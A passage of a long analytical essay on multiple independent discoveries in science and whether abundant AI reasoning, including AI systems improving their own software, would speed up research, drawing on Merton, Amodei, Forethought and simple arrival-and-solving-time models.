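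This behaviour is weaker evidence about discoveries in general. Priority disputes happen where several people are working on the same problem, so we learn little from them about a scientist whose problem interests nobody else. A scientist may also fear a rival who would have failed. Merton himself blamed much of this behaviour on the way science rewards originality. If being second brings almost no credit, even a small risk of it is a good reason for secrecy.

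Merton's claim is also hard to refute, because he set no time limit. If a discovery has had only one discoverer, one can always say that someone else would eventually have made it. The claim would bear on the pace of research only if it included a date by which the second discoverer would have succeeded.

### Genius as the work of many

Merton thought that genius still mattered under his view. He rejected both the theory that geniuses are responsible for every basic advance and the theory that science would have gone much the same way without them. In his account, other people would eventually make a scientific genius's discoveries, but it would take many of them, so one genius is equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent", as he put it in 1961. The University of Turku takes this to mean that science can do without any particular genius but moves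 faster with one.

His evidence was that great scientists take part in many multiples. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found the same pattern in a larger collection of cases. *Convergence* reports that scientists who were given more pages in encyclopedias had shared in more simultaneous discoveries, and that the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, had shared in thirty. Each of these discoveries had at least one other discoverer, so science did not depend on Kelvin for any of them, though few people could have made all thirty.

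If Merton is right, a country without a Kelvin could make the same discoveries by employing enough lesser physicists, though it might have to wait longer. But supporters of the ability explanation think that no number of ordinary scientists would make the most difficult discoveries within a reasonable time. Kelvin's thirty multiples can't settle the disagreement, because by definition someone else also made them. The evidence would have to come from discoveries with only one known discoverer, and Merton assumes that others would have made these too.

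### The collective brain

In "Innovation in the Collective Brain" (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich attribute the ability to innovate mainly to social networks. Russell and Muthukrishna explain in a summary that people learn selectively from those with more knowledge, skill or success, which spreads ideas through a society and brings previously isolated ones together. When these ideas come together in someone's mind, that person experiences an original insight, but others may have the same insight because the same ideas are reaching them.

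In this theory, three things influence the rate of innovation: how many people are connected and can learn from each other, how accurately they pass on knowledge (through schools, for example), and how varied the ideas they try are. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore recommend weaker patent laws, which would let inventors combine more ideas, and stronger social safety nets, which would let more people risk starting a company. Russell and Muthukrishna note that aluminium cost more than silver before Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found a cheap way to extract it. Chemists already had a strong incentive to look for one, so growing demand for the metal probably doesn't explain the timing.

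Ogburn would have agreed with much of this. He thought cultures in contact with others grow faster than isolated ones, and that people borrow far more than they invent. But Muthukrishna and Henrich treat ability as variable. They argue that schooling improves memory, self-control and abstract reasoning, and that the collective brain produced the historic rise in IQ scores. If so, the stock of knowledge and people's trained ability have grown together, so it is hard to tell from history how much each contributed.

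Russell and Muthukrishna say that an innovation doesn't need a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron. The comparison explains well why any one person may be replaceable, but the quality of individual minds could still matter, since a brain in which every neuron worked better might well think faster. The theory does give a reason to doubt that more minds always help, because people who have all learned the same things add little variety.

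### Discoveries ahead of their time

Critics of the emphasis on multiples say that it leaves out the individual. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) lists some of their complaints: science is partly an art, chance favours only the prepared mind, and creative people bring a particular education, focus and passion to their work. These complaints are fair, but they do not show that such people are rare enough to determine when a discovery happens. Several people may have the same education and be equally well prepared, as the collective-brain theory would predict.

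In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (*Scientific American*, 1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent asked what it means to say that a discovery is "ahead of its time", and whether scientific creations are any less unique than artistic ones.

One view of timing is that a discovery is premature if other scientists can't connect it to what they already accept, so they ignore it. Merton acknowledged that scientists have often published ideas or findings that nobody noticed until someone uncovered them or made the discovery again. A famous example from the list of multiples is Gregor Mendel's results of 1865, which three botanists found again in 1900.

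Premature discoveries partly support the ability explanation, because they show that an individual can be decades ahead of everyone else. But if a field ignores a result for thirty years, the early discoverer has moved the discovery earlier without doing much for the field's progress. Progress then had to wait for something that made the result intelligible or useful to others, and the accumulation explanation can account for that.

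The answer to Stent's question about uniqueness depends on how much detail one includes in describing a discovery. *Convergence* points out that Newton and Leibniz developed different methods for the calculus, and that the two astronomers who predicted Neptune calculated different orbits, which happened to coincide in 1846. The details of a scientific discovery can be as personal as a poem, even when others reach the same general result. They can also have lasting effects. Russell and Muthukrishna note that mathematicians still rely on Leibniz's notation, so if only Newton had found the calculus, we would have the same theorems but perhaps a less convenient way to write them.

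### Near-misses

A supporter of the ability explanation can also point to near-misses, in which people had the question and apparently all the knowledge they needed but did not take the final step. If a missing piece of knowledge were all that had delayed a discovery, whoever obtained it should have made the discovery. The inventors who kept interrupting the current after Reis are one example. According to *Convergence*, some people think Malthus himself came close to the theory of natural selection.

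Nuclear research during the Second World War is an unusually well-documented case. The physicist Spencer Weart compared the work of seven teams that secrecy had largely cut off from one another. Six of them, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, arrived at the four-factor formula, used to work out what a nuclear chain reaction requires. The Japanese team came close but never reached it.

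On the whole, this case supports the accumulation view. Six of the seven teams succeeded within a few years, so the final step can't have required very rare talent. Every team consisted of trained physicists, though, and an ordinary group of people would have made no progress. The Japanese team may have failed for lack of ability, or equally for lack of time, data or materials.

Four of the six teams that found the formula largely ignored it as merely theoretical. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them went on to build a bomb. Most of the teams either did not see what the formula was good for or were in no position to use it. A researcher with better judgement might have helped in the first situation but not in the second.

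Near-misses are better evidence for the ability explanation when they continue for a long time and involve many capable people, as they did with the telephone. Even then, one has to show that nothing besides ability was missing. Perhaps the inventors of the 1860s failed because they had little reason to send speech, since the crowded telegraph lines that set Bell and Gray to work became a pressing problem only later. The final step, using a varying current, also seems more obvious to people who already know about the telephone.

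### Whether a discovery can be both inevitable and late

Calling a discovery "inevitable" can mean that somebody will make it sooner or later, or that somebody will make it at about a certain date. Multiple independent discoveries of the same thing are often good evidence for the first claim, but only the second conflicts with the view that more able people would speed up research.

Suppose that everything a discovery needs is available and ten researchers are working on it, each with a one per cent chance of success in any year. They will take about ten years on average. With a five per cent chance each, they would take about two and a half years, and with a tenth of one per cent, about a century. In all three cases somebody almost certainly makes the discovery eventually, so it is inevitable in the weak sense, but the researchers' ability changes the date by decades. If the discovery also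 needs an instrument that nobody will build for another fifty years, greater ability can shorten that part of the wait only by helping someone build the instrument sooner.

Merton saw that inevitability depends on conditions of this kind. He wrote that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. We therefore do not know how many scientists are needed, or how competent they must be, to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if a funding agency cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for a while.

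The dates in Ogburn and Thomas's list give a rough idea of how much individuals can matter. If the second discoverer did not know of the first, the gap between their dates suggests how long the world would have waited had the first never lived. For the telephone, the gap is no more than a few months. But the list credits Blaise Pascal with a theorem about hexagons in 1639 and Colin Maclaurin with the same theorem in 1719 or 1720. It also credits Giovanni Saccheri with a doctrine about parallel lines in 1733 and Nikolai Lobachevsky with the same doctrine in 1840. By this measure, Pascal was about eighty years ahead of the next person and Saccheri more than a century. Ogburn said that most of the wide gaps have special explanations, so any single case is weak evidence.

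These gaps are a biased sample, however. As Ogburn said, when a discovery becomes known quickly, other people stop looking for it. A rival a month behind may still publish, but one who needed another thirty years won't, so a list of multiples leaves out many long gaps. It also leaves out researchers like Hadamard, who dropped their work but might otherwise have finished soon afterwards. Unless we know how common each kind of omission is, we can't tell from the list how long someone else would typically have taken to make the same discovery.

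The accumulation and ability explanations still differ on how long that wait is. If it is usually a few months, the growth of accumulated knowledge determines when discoveries are made, but if it is often decades, exceptional people make a large difference to the timing.

Ability and accumulation also affect each other. A discovery made thirty years early can give other scientists thirty more years to build on it, if they notice it. The growth of knowledge may in turn demand more ability. Ogburn asked whether people would one day need forty or fifty years of education to prepare for life, or whether they would have to specialize ever more narrowly. If he was right to worry, a person who can learn quickly and keep several fields in mind becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates, even if accumulated knowledge is what makes each new discovery possible.

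## The view that abundant reasoning would speed up research

If knowledge keeps growing beyond what one person can learn, a machine that could master every field would have an advantage over any human scientist. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect such machines to speed up research enormously. They accept that research is also limited by experiments, equipment and time. But they think a shortage of reasoning delays many discoveries, and that with enough reasoning researchers could work around many of those other limits.

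### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that abundant reasoning would speed up research. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

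How much such a system would help depends on what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", which are low wherever something else is the bottleneck. He lists five possible limits. Cells and animals take a fixed time to grow or react, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that vastly more computing power would let us predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

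Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen with time. Researchers who can't hurry an experiment on live animals might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and physicists who lack data might design a bigger accelerator. A lack of other inputs would therefore limit the benefits of greater intelligence at first, but researchers would gradually use that intelligence to find ways around those limits.

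He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented and creative researchers. One reason is that the same few people make many of them, which suggests that skill matters more than random search. Scientists could also often have made them years earlier, and the successful projects were often cheap ones that nobody thought promising. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

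At ten times the present rate, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is open to even 1,000 years of progress in that time, because separate lines of research can run in parallel. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, since some experiments have to follow others and laboratories take time to build. He doesn't think clinical trials would prevent the tenfold speed-up. In his view, they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

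Amodei calls all this a guess. His most relevant claim for the history of discovery is that scientists could have made many discoveries years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. By his account, biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If they had everything else they needed, better reasoning could have saved decades. But if they learned only late in that period how the system cuts DNA, they lacked the necessary knowledge for most of those years, as the accumulation explanation would predict.

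His other reasons are weaker. People who make several major discoveries may be unusually able, but they may also have better laboratories and more money than their rivals. Amodei also says that the scientific community often fails to support promising work, such as the early research on mRNA vaccines. Extra researchers would not have shortened that delay if they had struggled to get funding too, though better judgement by funders might have.

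### AI systems that improve AI software

AI systems that can do research could also do research on AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected this to happen but thought it would matter less than people imagine, because data, experiments and the other limits would still hold science back. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei wrote that this feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month" and thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. The two statements are compatible because the footnote is about the speed of science outside AI.

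Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse this feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, from choosing research questions to testing the results, and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress can then come only from better software, which includes training methods, data and the design of the systems. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, or better ones, and they improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

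Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example that measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than eight months in total. Physical limits would stop this in reality, but progress could be extremely fast before then.

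In the general rule, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The level of software, S, is therefore proportional to E to the power *r*, where E is the total effort. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. Progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and with an *r* of 0.7 it takes 35 per cent longer. The rule belongs to a family of models that the economist Charles Jones and others have used to explain economic growth.

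Because *r* compares research effort with its results, Eth and Davidson could estimate it from past human research. They relied mostly on figures from the research group Epoch, which compared improvements in several kinds of software with the growth in research effort.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Solvers for problems in formal logic | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), by data needed | 1.6 |
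| Image recognition, by computing power needed for training | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures research effort by the number of researchers, which would be misleading if the average researcher became better or worse. These figures cover only efficiency, but software has also given AI systems new abilities, and some improvements multiply the effect of others. Eth and Davidson therefore raised their best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4.

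Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the past improvements came while computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments every year, and they may have found easy improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, both advantages would disappear. At the bottom of the new range, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. At the top, it would take about 70 per cent as long. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether progress would accelerate or slow down. Eth and Davidson call acceleration "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

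Progress could be fast for a while even while slowing down. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which came from more and better hardware as well as better software.

The main objection is that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same machines. They could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a new system can take months, which might also delay progress. But if software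 becomes thirty times as efficient, developers can use part of the gain to train a system three times as fast and the rest to make it larger. These replies show how progress might continue, but not how fast, and Eth and Davidson accept that such workarounds could lower *r* substantially.

Forethought's follow-up paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would fit in more than ten. In one outcome it describes, 30,000 AI researchers as good as the top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, are replaced by 30 million much better ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

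AI software is an unusually favourable case for the view that reasoning determines how fast research goes. Researchers already know the question, which is how to get more out of a given amount of computing power. They can test answers on a computer, often without waiting for organisms to grow or patients to recover. Biologists often have neither advantage. Even if Forethought is right about AI software, the claim that the resulting systems would speed up other sciences still depends on arguments like Amodei's.

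### What slower researchers would achieve

Ogburn could not tell from history what a large change in ability would do, because ability had hardly changed. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to avoid this problem with a thought experiment. They ask how much progress an AI company would lose with fewer, slower and less able researchers, and use the answer to estimate how much it would gain if its researchers were more numerous, faster and more able. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

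| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Nobody above the present median | The present mixture | All at the level of the world's best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland expect NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about twenty times.

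AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many staff as NormalCorp, while NormalCorp has only five times as many as SlowCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for the difficulty of using many people at once. They assume that extra staff help less when a company already has thousands, so both increases are worth about a threefold gain.

The argument depends on how well the reader thinks SlowCorp would do. Greenblatt and Lifland say that readers who think it would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp. But readers who think SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, yet expect little from automation, have to explain why more reasoning would stop helping at about the level human researchers happen to have reached.

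One possible explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and computers. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest much less, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't help much without more land. In the same way, AutomatedCorp's researchers might have far more ideas than they could test.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and the field kept progressing. If research worked only within a narrow range of computing power per researcher, such a large change should have revealed the limit. They also point out that companies can't hire much faster or better employees at any price, so there is no reason to think the present level of human ability is ideal.

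The growth in computing power shows that researchers can use far more of it, but AutomatedCorp would have too little for its researchers. Researchers also had more than a decade to adapt their methods to the growth. An improvement that works in a small AI system can fail in a large one, so the number of large experiments a company can afford might limit progress. Cleverer staff would not by themselves raise that number. AutomatedCorp could build smaller systems, which would let it run many experiments at close to full size, but it would give up some of the benefits of scale.

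Greenblatt and Lifland support the symmetry with another thought experiment, about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. If these aliens imagined an automated company, it would be much like one of our ordinary companies. They would be wrong to assume that faster researchers could not help, and we may be in their position. This is a good reason not to treat human ability as a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show that the next increase would help as much as the last one. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments that vary the amount of labour could show that it would not.

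### Forgotten results

The argument about slow corporations applies to research that still needs experiments. But in some cases somebody has already found the answer, and the people who need it don't know it exists. A machine that could read and understand the entire scientific literature might find it for them.

One example is belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected facts, in which each point repeatedly passes numbers to its neighbours. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982 as a way for computers to reason under uncertainty. Robert Gallager had published much the same procedure in 1962 as a way to correct errors in coded messages. Radford Neal recognized in 1996 that the two were the same. A computer of the 1960s could have run the method, so neither a lack of equipment nor a lack of published knowledge explains the delay until 1982. With enough AI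 systems, someone with a probability problem in the 1960s could have had them read every published paper and report which ones might help.

Pearl's and Gallager's versions were not quite interchangeable. Pearl wanted exact answers and at first limited himself to networks without loops, while Gallager accepted approximate answers but applied the procedure only to codes. The method became most useful when researchers combined Pearl's wide range of problems with Gallager's tolerance for approximation. To make this connection, an AI system would have had to recognize the similarity despite the different vocabularies and realize that a trick for decoding messages could solve other problems. It would have needed good judgement as well as fast reading, but not a new experiment.

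Amodei makes a similar but broader claim. He thinks scientists who were better at connecting facts that somebody already knows could make hundreds of major discoveries in biology. If he is right, more reasoning could speed up some research almost immediately.

Older cases suggest that searching the literature would help only under certain conditions. A search would not have found the results Cavendish left unpublished. It could have turned up Jordan's overlooked theorem about permutations, but the theorem would have done little for mathematics until somebody had a use for it. Finding Mendel's paper before 1900 would have helped only biologists who could see what it meant. The argument is strongest where people are already asking a clear question and the answer is in a field they don't read.

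### Ability beyond the human range

Humans made every discovery in the historical record. That record may be a fair guide to what more ability would do if the best human scientists are close to the highest ability that research can use. But we can't learn from it what much higher ability would do, if such ability is possible, because nobody has had it. Forethought notes that humans were the first life on Earth intelligent enough to do science and are presumably not the most intelligent form of life possible.

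The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein to argue that small increases in ability could lead to much greater achievements. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein introduced special relativity, explained Brownian motion and proposed that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. His brain was presumably not much larger or better trained than those of other leading physicists, yet he achieved far more than they did that year. If a small difference between human brains can matter so much, a machine somewhat above Einstein's level might solve problems that would take everyone else decades.

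One reader of the essay objected that Einstein may have stood out because he was slightly ahead of everyone else, since the first person to reach a new group of problems can solve many of them before others arrive. His lead would then not show that ability has a much larger effect at his level. Another reader thought that his advantage came more from creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas than from raw ability. If so, a machine that was only better at calculation might not have it. A third pointed out that plenty of highly intelligent people have worked in science since Einstein without producing many breakthroughs on the scale of his 1905 work, which suggests that the remaining problems are harder.

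Like Mendel's work, Einstein's proposal about light was a premature discovery. According to the essay, nearly all physicists rejected light quanta for years, even after Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed Einstein's predictions, and most doubts ended only in 1923. A large group of very able machines might avoid this delay, since they could assess one another's ideas and carry on without waiting for human scientists to agree.

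The strength of this argument depends on how far machines will surpass human ability. A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei gives no reason to think AI would stop at about the level of the best humans, and thought it more likely that AI systems would become far smarter and more numerous within the period he describes. If so, his forecast is too cautious if intelligence can find ways around the other limits, but not if the remaining delays come from experiments that nobody can speed up. Since nobody has seen research at that level of ability, the historical record is only weak evidence against large gains and cannot be used to estimate their size.

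### Whether machines could also ask the questions

The cultural-lag explanation suggests a different objection to all these arguments, which is that researchers would still have to wait for the right questions.

People who expect large gains from AI can reply that asking questions is itself a kind of reasoning. Amodei says that critics wrongly picture AI as a tool for analysing data that others have collected. He envisions a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, directs people and invents new measurement methods. Forethought likewise expects future systems to formulate research questions. On this view, a question needn't concern a whole society before somebody answers it, because a single system could notice that two accepted facts don't fit together and begin investigating the same day.

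This is a good reply to part of the objection. Turning a vague concern into a definite problem, as Malthus did, takes thought, and an AI system might do it well. It could also work on concerns that people expressed long ago but never pursued. If reasoning became abundant, AI systems could explore questions that few people care about, and researchers would depend less on popular concerns when choosing what to study.

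The reply is less convincing where questions arise from new experiences. Joule, for example, could not study the efficiency of electric motors until they existed. A reasoning system in 1800 could have asked how heat and work are related, but it would have had no electric motors to measure and little reason to prefer this question to thousands of others. Even if reasoning is abundant, somebody also has to choose among questions when the experiments are expensive.

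The systems might also all ask the same questions. An AI system that learns mainly from human writing learns which problems people already find important, and millions of copies of it would add little variety to the collective brain. Without more variety, much of the extra reasoning would be duplicated. Greenblatt and Lifland note that AI researchers could each match the best human and still do worse than a group of humans, because the AIs would think too much alike to find the best ideas. They assume that somebody has solved this problem by the time AutomatedCorp exists. Developers might do so by training different systems on different material, or by giving each one a different field to explore.

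## What frequent simultaneous discovery would imply about extra reasoning

Extra reasoning can shorten the search for an answer more easily than the wait for a question or an instrument. Simultaneous discoveries are evidence about how long the search takes. If two people usually find an answer within months of each other, the search probably doesn't take decades, so extra reasoning may not save much time. This argument depends on several assumptions, which a simple model helps to show.

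### Arrival time and solving time

In a simple model of a line of research, each discovery has to wait for the one before it. The arrival time, A, is the number of years until the knowledge needed to answer the next question exists and people are asking that question in a form they can answer. The solving time, S, is the number of years from then until somebody first finds the answer. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured A and S for science as a whole.

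Suppose that reasoning becomes s times as productive, and that this shortens the solving time S but not the arrival time A. A discovery that used to take A + S years now takes A + S/s years, so research speeds up by a factor of (A + S) / (A + S/s). However large s is, this factor can't exceed 1 + S/A, because researchers still have to wait out the arrival time.

| Arrival time | Solving time | Speed-up if reasoning is ten times as productive | Highest possible speed-up |
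|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 years | 1.09 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 20 years | 5.5 times | 11 times |

Discoveries in both fields initially come 22 years apart, so a historian who knew only the dates couldn't distinguish them. Yet the better reasoning barely speeds up one field, while it makes the other more than five times as fast.

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a computer runs when it has more processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the law as 1/((1 − p) + p/N), where p is the share of a job that N processors can divide among themselves. Substituting S/(A + S) for p and s for N gives the formula above. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that extra processors can do more jobs in the same time, even though they may not finish one job much sooner. Research could benefit similarly if many questions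 are open at once.

The model is too strict in assuming that reasoning can't shorten the arrival time, since people use reasoning to frame questions and design instruments. Suppose a discovery has an arrival time of twenty years, half of which consists of such work, and a solving time of two years. If both the work and the solving become ten times as fast, the discovery takes 11.2 years instead of 22, and research goes almost twice as fast. The remaining ten years of waiting keep the gain below 2.2 times, however good the reasoning becomes.

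### Estimating solving time from multiples

Suppose many people work independently on an answerable question, each with a small chance of success that stays the same from year to year. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI systems and derives that K equally promising lines of work reach a first discovery about K times as fast as one. The time it takes to solve the question therefore depends on both how hard it is and how many people are working on it.

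When one researcher finds the answer, the others don't hear of it until publication d years later, so they keep working. If there are many of them, losing one researcher hardly changes their combined chance of success. The probability that at least one of them also finds the answer before publication is about 1 − e^(−d/S), where S is the solving time in years. If publication takes a year, the chance of a second discovery is 39 per cent when the solving time is two years, but only 5 per cent when it is twenty.

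Frequent multiples therefore suggest short solving times. But we can't infer arrival times from them, and the gain from extra reasoning depends on the ratio between the two. Suppose solving a question takes two years in each of two fields, but the next question takes twenty years to arrive in the first field and ten weeks in the second. Second discoverers are equally common in both, yet tenfold better reasoning speeds up research by 9 per cent in the first field and makes it about 5.5 times as fast in the second.

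The chance of a second discoverer also depends on the publication delay. With a solving time of two years, cutting the delay from a year to three months lowers that chance from 39 to 12 per cent. Multiples could therefore become rarer because results are published sooner, even if questions are no harder than before.

Having few people work on a question has a similar effect. If only two equally able people are working on it, only one is left after the first success, and the chance of a second discovery within a year falls from 39 to 22 per cent. If only one person is working on it, there can be no second discoverer. Singletons may therefore come from easy questions that few people noticed as well as from very hard ones, and extra reasoning could help with both.

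### How the estimate can mislead

Questions differ greatly in difficulty, and most simultaneous discoveries come from the easy ones. Mathematicians took 8 years to prove the Adams conjecture, 24 to prove the Weil conjectures, 60 to prove one of Burnside's conjectures and 78 to prove Heawood's, according to the dates in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

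Suppose half of a field's questions have a solving time of six months and the other half have a solving time of 50 years. With a publication delay of one year, second discoverers turn up for 86 per cent of the easy questions and 2 per cent of the hard ones, or 44 per cent overall. Someone who assumed all the questions were equally hard would infer a solving time of less than two years, when the average is about 25 years. If the arrival time is two years, they would expect tenfold better reasoning to make research 1.7 times as fast. It would actually make research about six times as fast, because nearly all the time that reasoning could save is in the hard questions, which rarely produce simultaneous discoveries.

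The time between a conjecture and its proof may also include a wait for new mathematical tools, which counts as part of the arrival time. The prime number theorem may be an example, since 37 years passed before two separate proofs appeared in 1896. If the chance of a proof had been constant, with an average wait of 37 years, a second proof would have had a less than 3 per cent chance of appearing within a year of the first. The close dates suggest that something had recently made the proof easier, though a single case could be a coincidence.

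Seekers also influence one another, which can make multiples rarer or more common. Hadamard made them rarer by abandoning questions that others were pursuing. Companies may make them more common. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, report that in theoretical work on patent races, competing firms choose research projects that are more similar than would be best for society. Teams that use the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. If they succeed at the same time, the formula overestimates how easy the question was.

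*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the assumption of independence on four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's. If many people each have a small and independent chance of making a discovery, the number of discoverers should follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. All four collections contain too many large groups to fit this distribution, so Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent. The result doesn't prove that the discoverers influenced each other, because differences in difficulty or in the number of people looking could produce the same pattern. But any of these causes would make the simple formula unreliable.

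Historical records favour famous cases, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. A constant one per cent chance of being settled each year fits the data fairly well and implies an average wait of 100 years. Bergal fitted a similar curve in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, and found that half of such conjectures remain open after 117 years, which implies an average wait of about 170 years.

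At that rate, simultaneous proofs would be very rare. But lists of famous conjectures make solving times look too long, because a conjecture proved within five years seldom becomes famous enough to be included. Hisano and Sornette think their list is missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to solve, and they had too little data to tell which of several mathematical curves was correct. Lists of famous multiples make solving times look too short, because a close race or a priority dispute helps to make a discovery famous.

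### Two readings of the cultural-lag explanation

The cultural-lag explanation leaves open how quickly researchers find an answer once existing science makes it possible, and whether unanswered questions accumulate. Different assumptions about these two points lead to opposite conclusions about whether extra reasoning would speed up research.

Frequent simultaneous discovery may mean that researchers answer questions soon after they become answerable. Most of the time before a discovery would then be spent waiting for a concern to spread through society or for somebody to turn it into a definite problem. Extra reasoning would add little, because enough people would already be waiting to work on each question.

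On the other reading, culture produces questions faster than researchers can answer them, so a backlog builds up. Suppose there are 100 open questions that existing knowledge could answer, 5 new ones arrive each year, and researchers gain enough reasoning capacity to answer 50 a year. The backlog shrinks by 45 questions a year and is gone after about 2.2 years. From then on, researchers can answer only the 5 new questions each year, despite having capacity for 50.

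The long-run effect on the pace of discovery depends on what the pace was before. If researchers had been answering 5 questions a year, the pile was stable, and the extra reasoning produces a burst of discoveries before the pace returns to 5. If they had been answering 3 a year, the pile was growing, and the pace eventually rises from 3 to 5. Society also gets each answer sooner. With a stable pile of 100 questions and 5 answers a year, a question waits twenty years on average, and the extra reasoning nearly eliminates that wait.

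The frequency of multiples could help to decide between the readings. On the same numbers, if researchers spread their efforts evenly over the pile, each question takes about twenty years to solve and has only a 5 per cent chance of a second discoverer within a year. Frequent multiples would therefore be evidence against a large pile of questions that all receive equal attention, but they would be compatible with a large pile if researchers crowd around a few fashionable questions and neglect the rest.

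The pace falls back to 5 a year only if questions keep arriving at the same rate. Answers often lead to new questions, as the first electric motors led Joule to ask how much work they could do. Suppose that every two answers raise one new question. The pile then takes five years to empty, and the pace settles at 10 a year, because those 10 answers raise 5 new questions, which add to the 5 from outside science. If every ten answers raise nine questions, the pile never shrinks and researchers can go on answering 50 a year. The long-term gain from extra reasoning depends heavily on how many new questions each answer raises.

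Some evidence suggests that more researchers produce more questions. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures on their list grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1850 and 2000, close to the growth rate of the world's population. They used population as a rough substitute for the number of mathematicians, which probably grew faster. The evidence is also limited to mathematics, where people can often pose new questions without waiting for instruments or for society to change.

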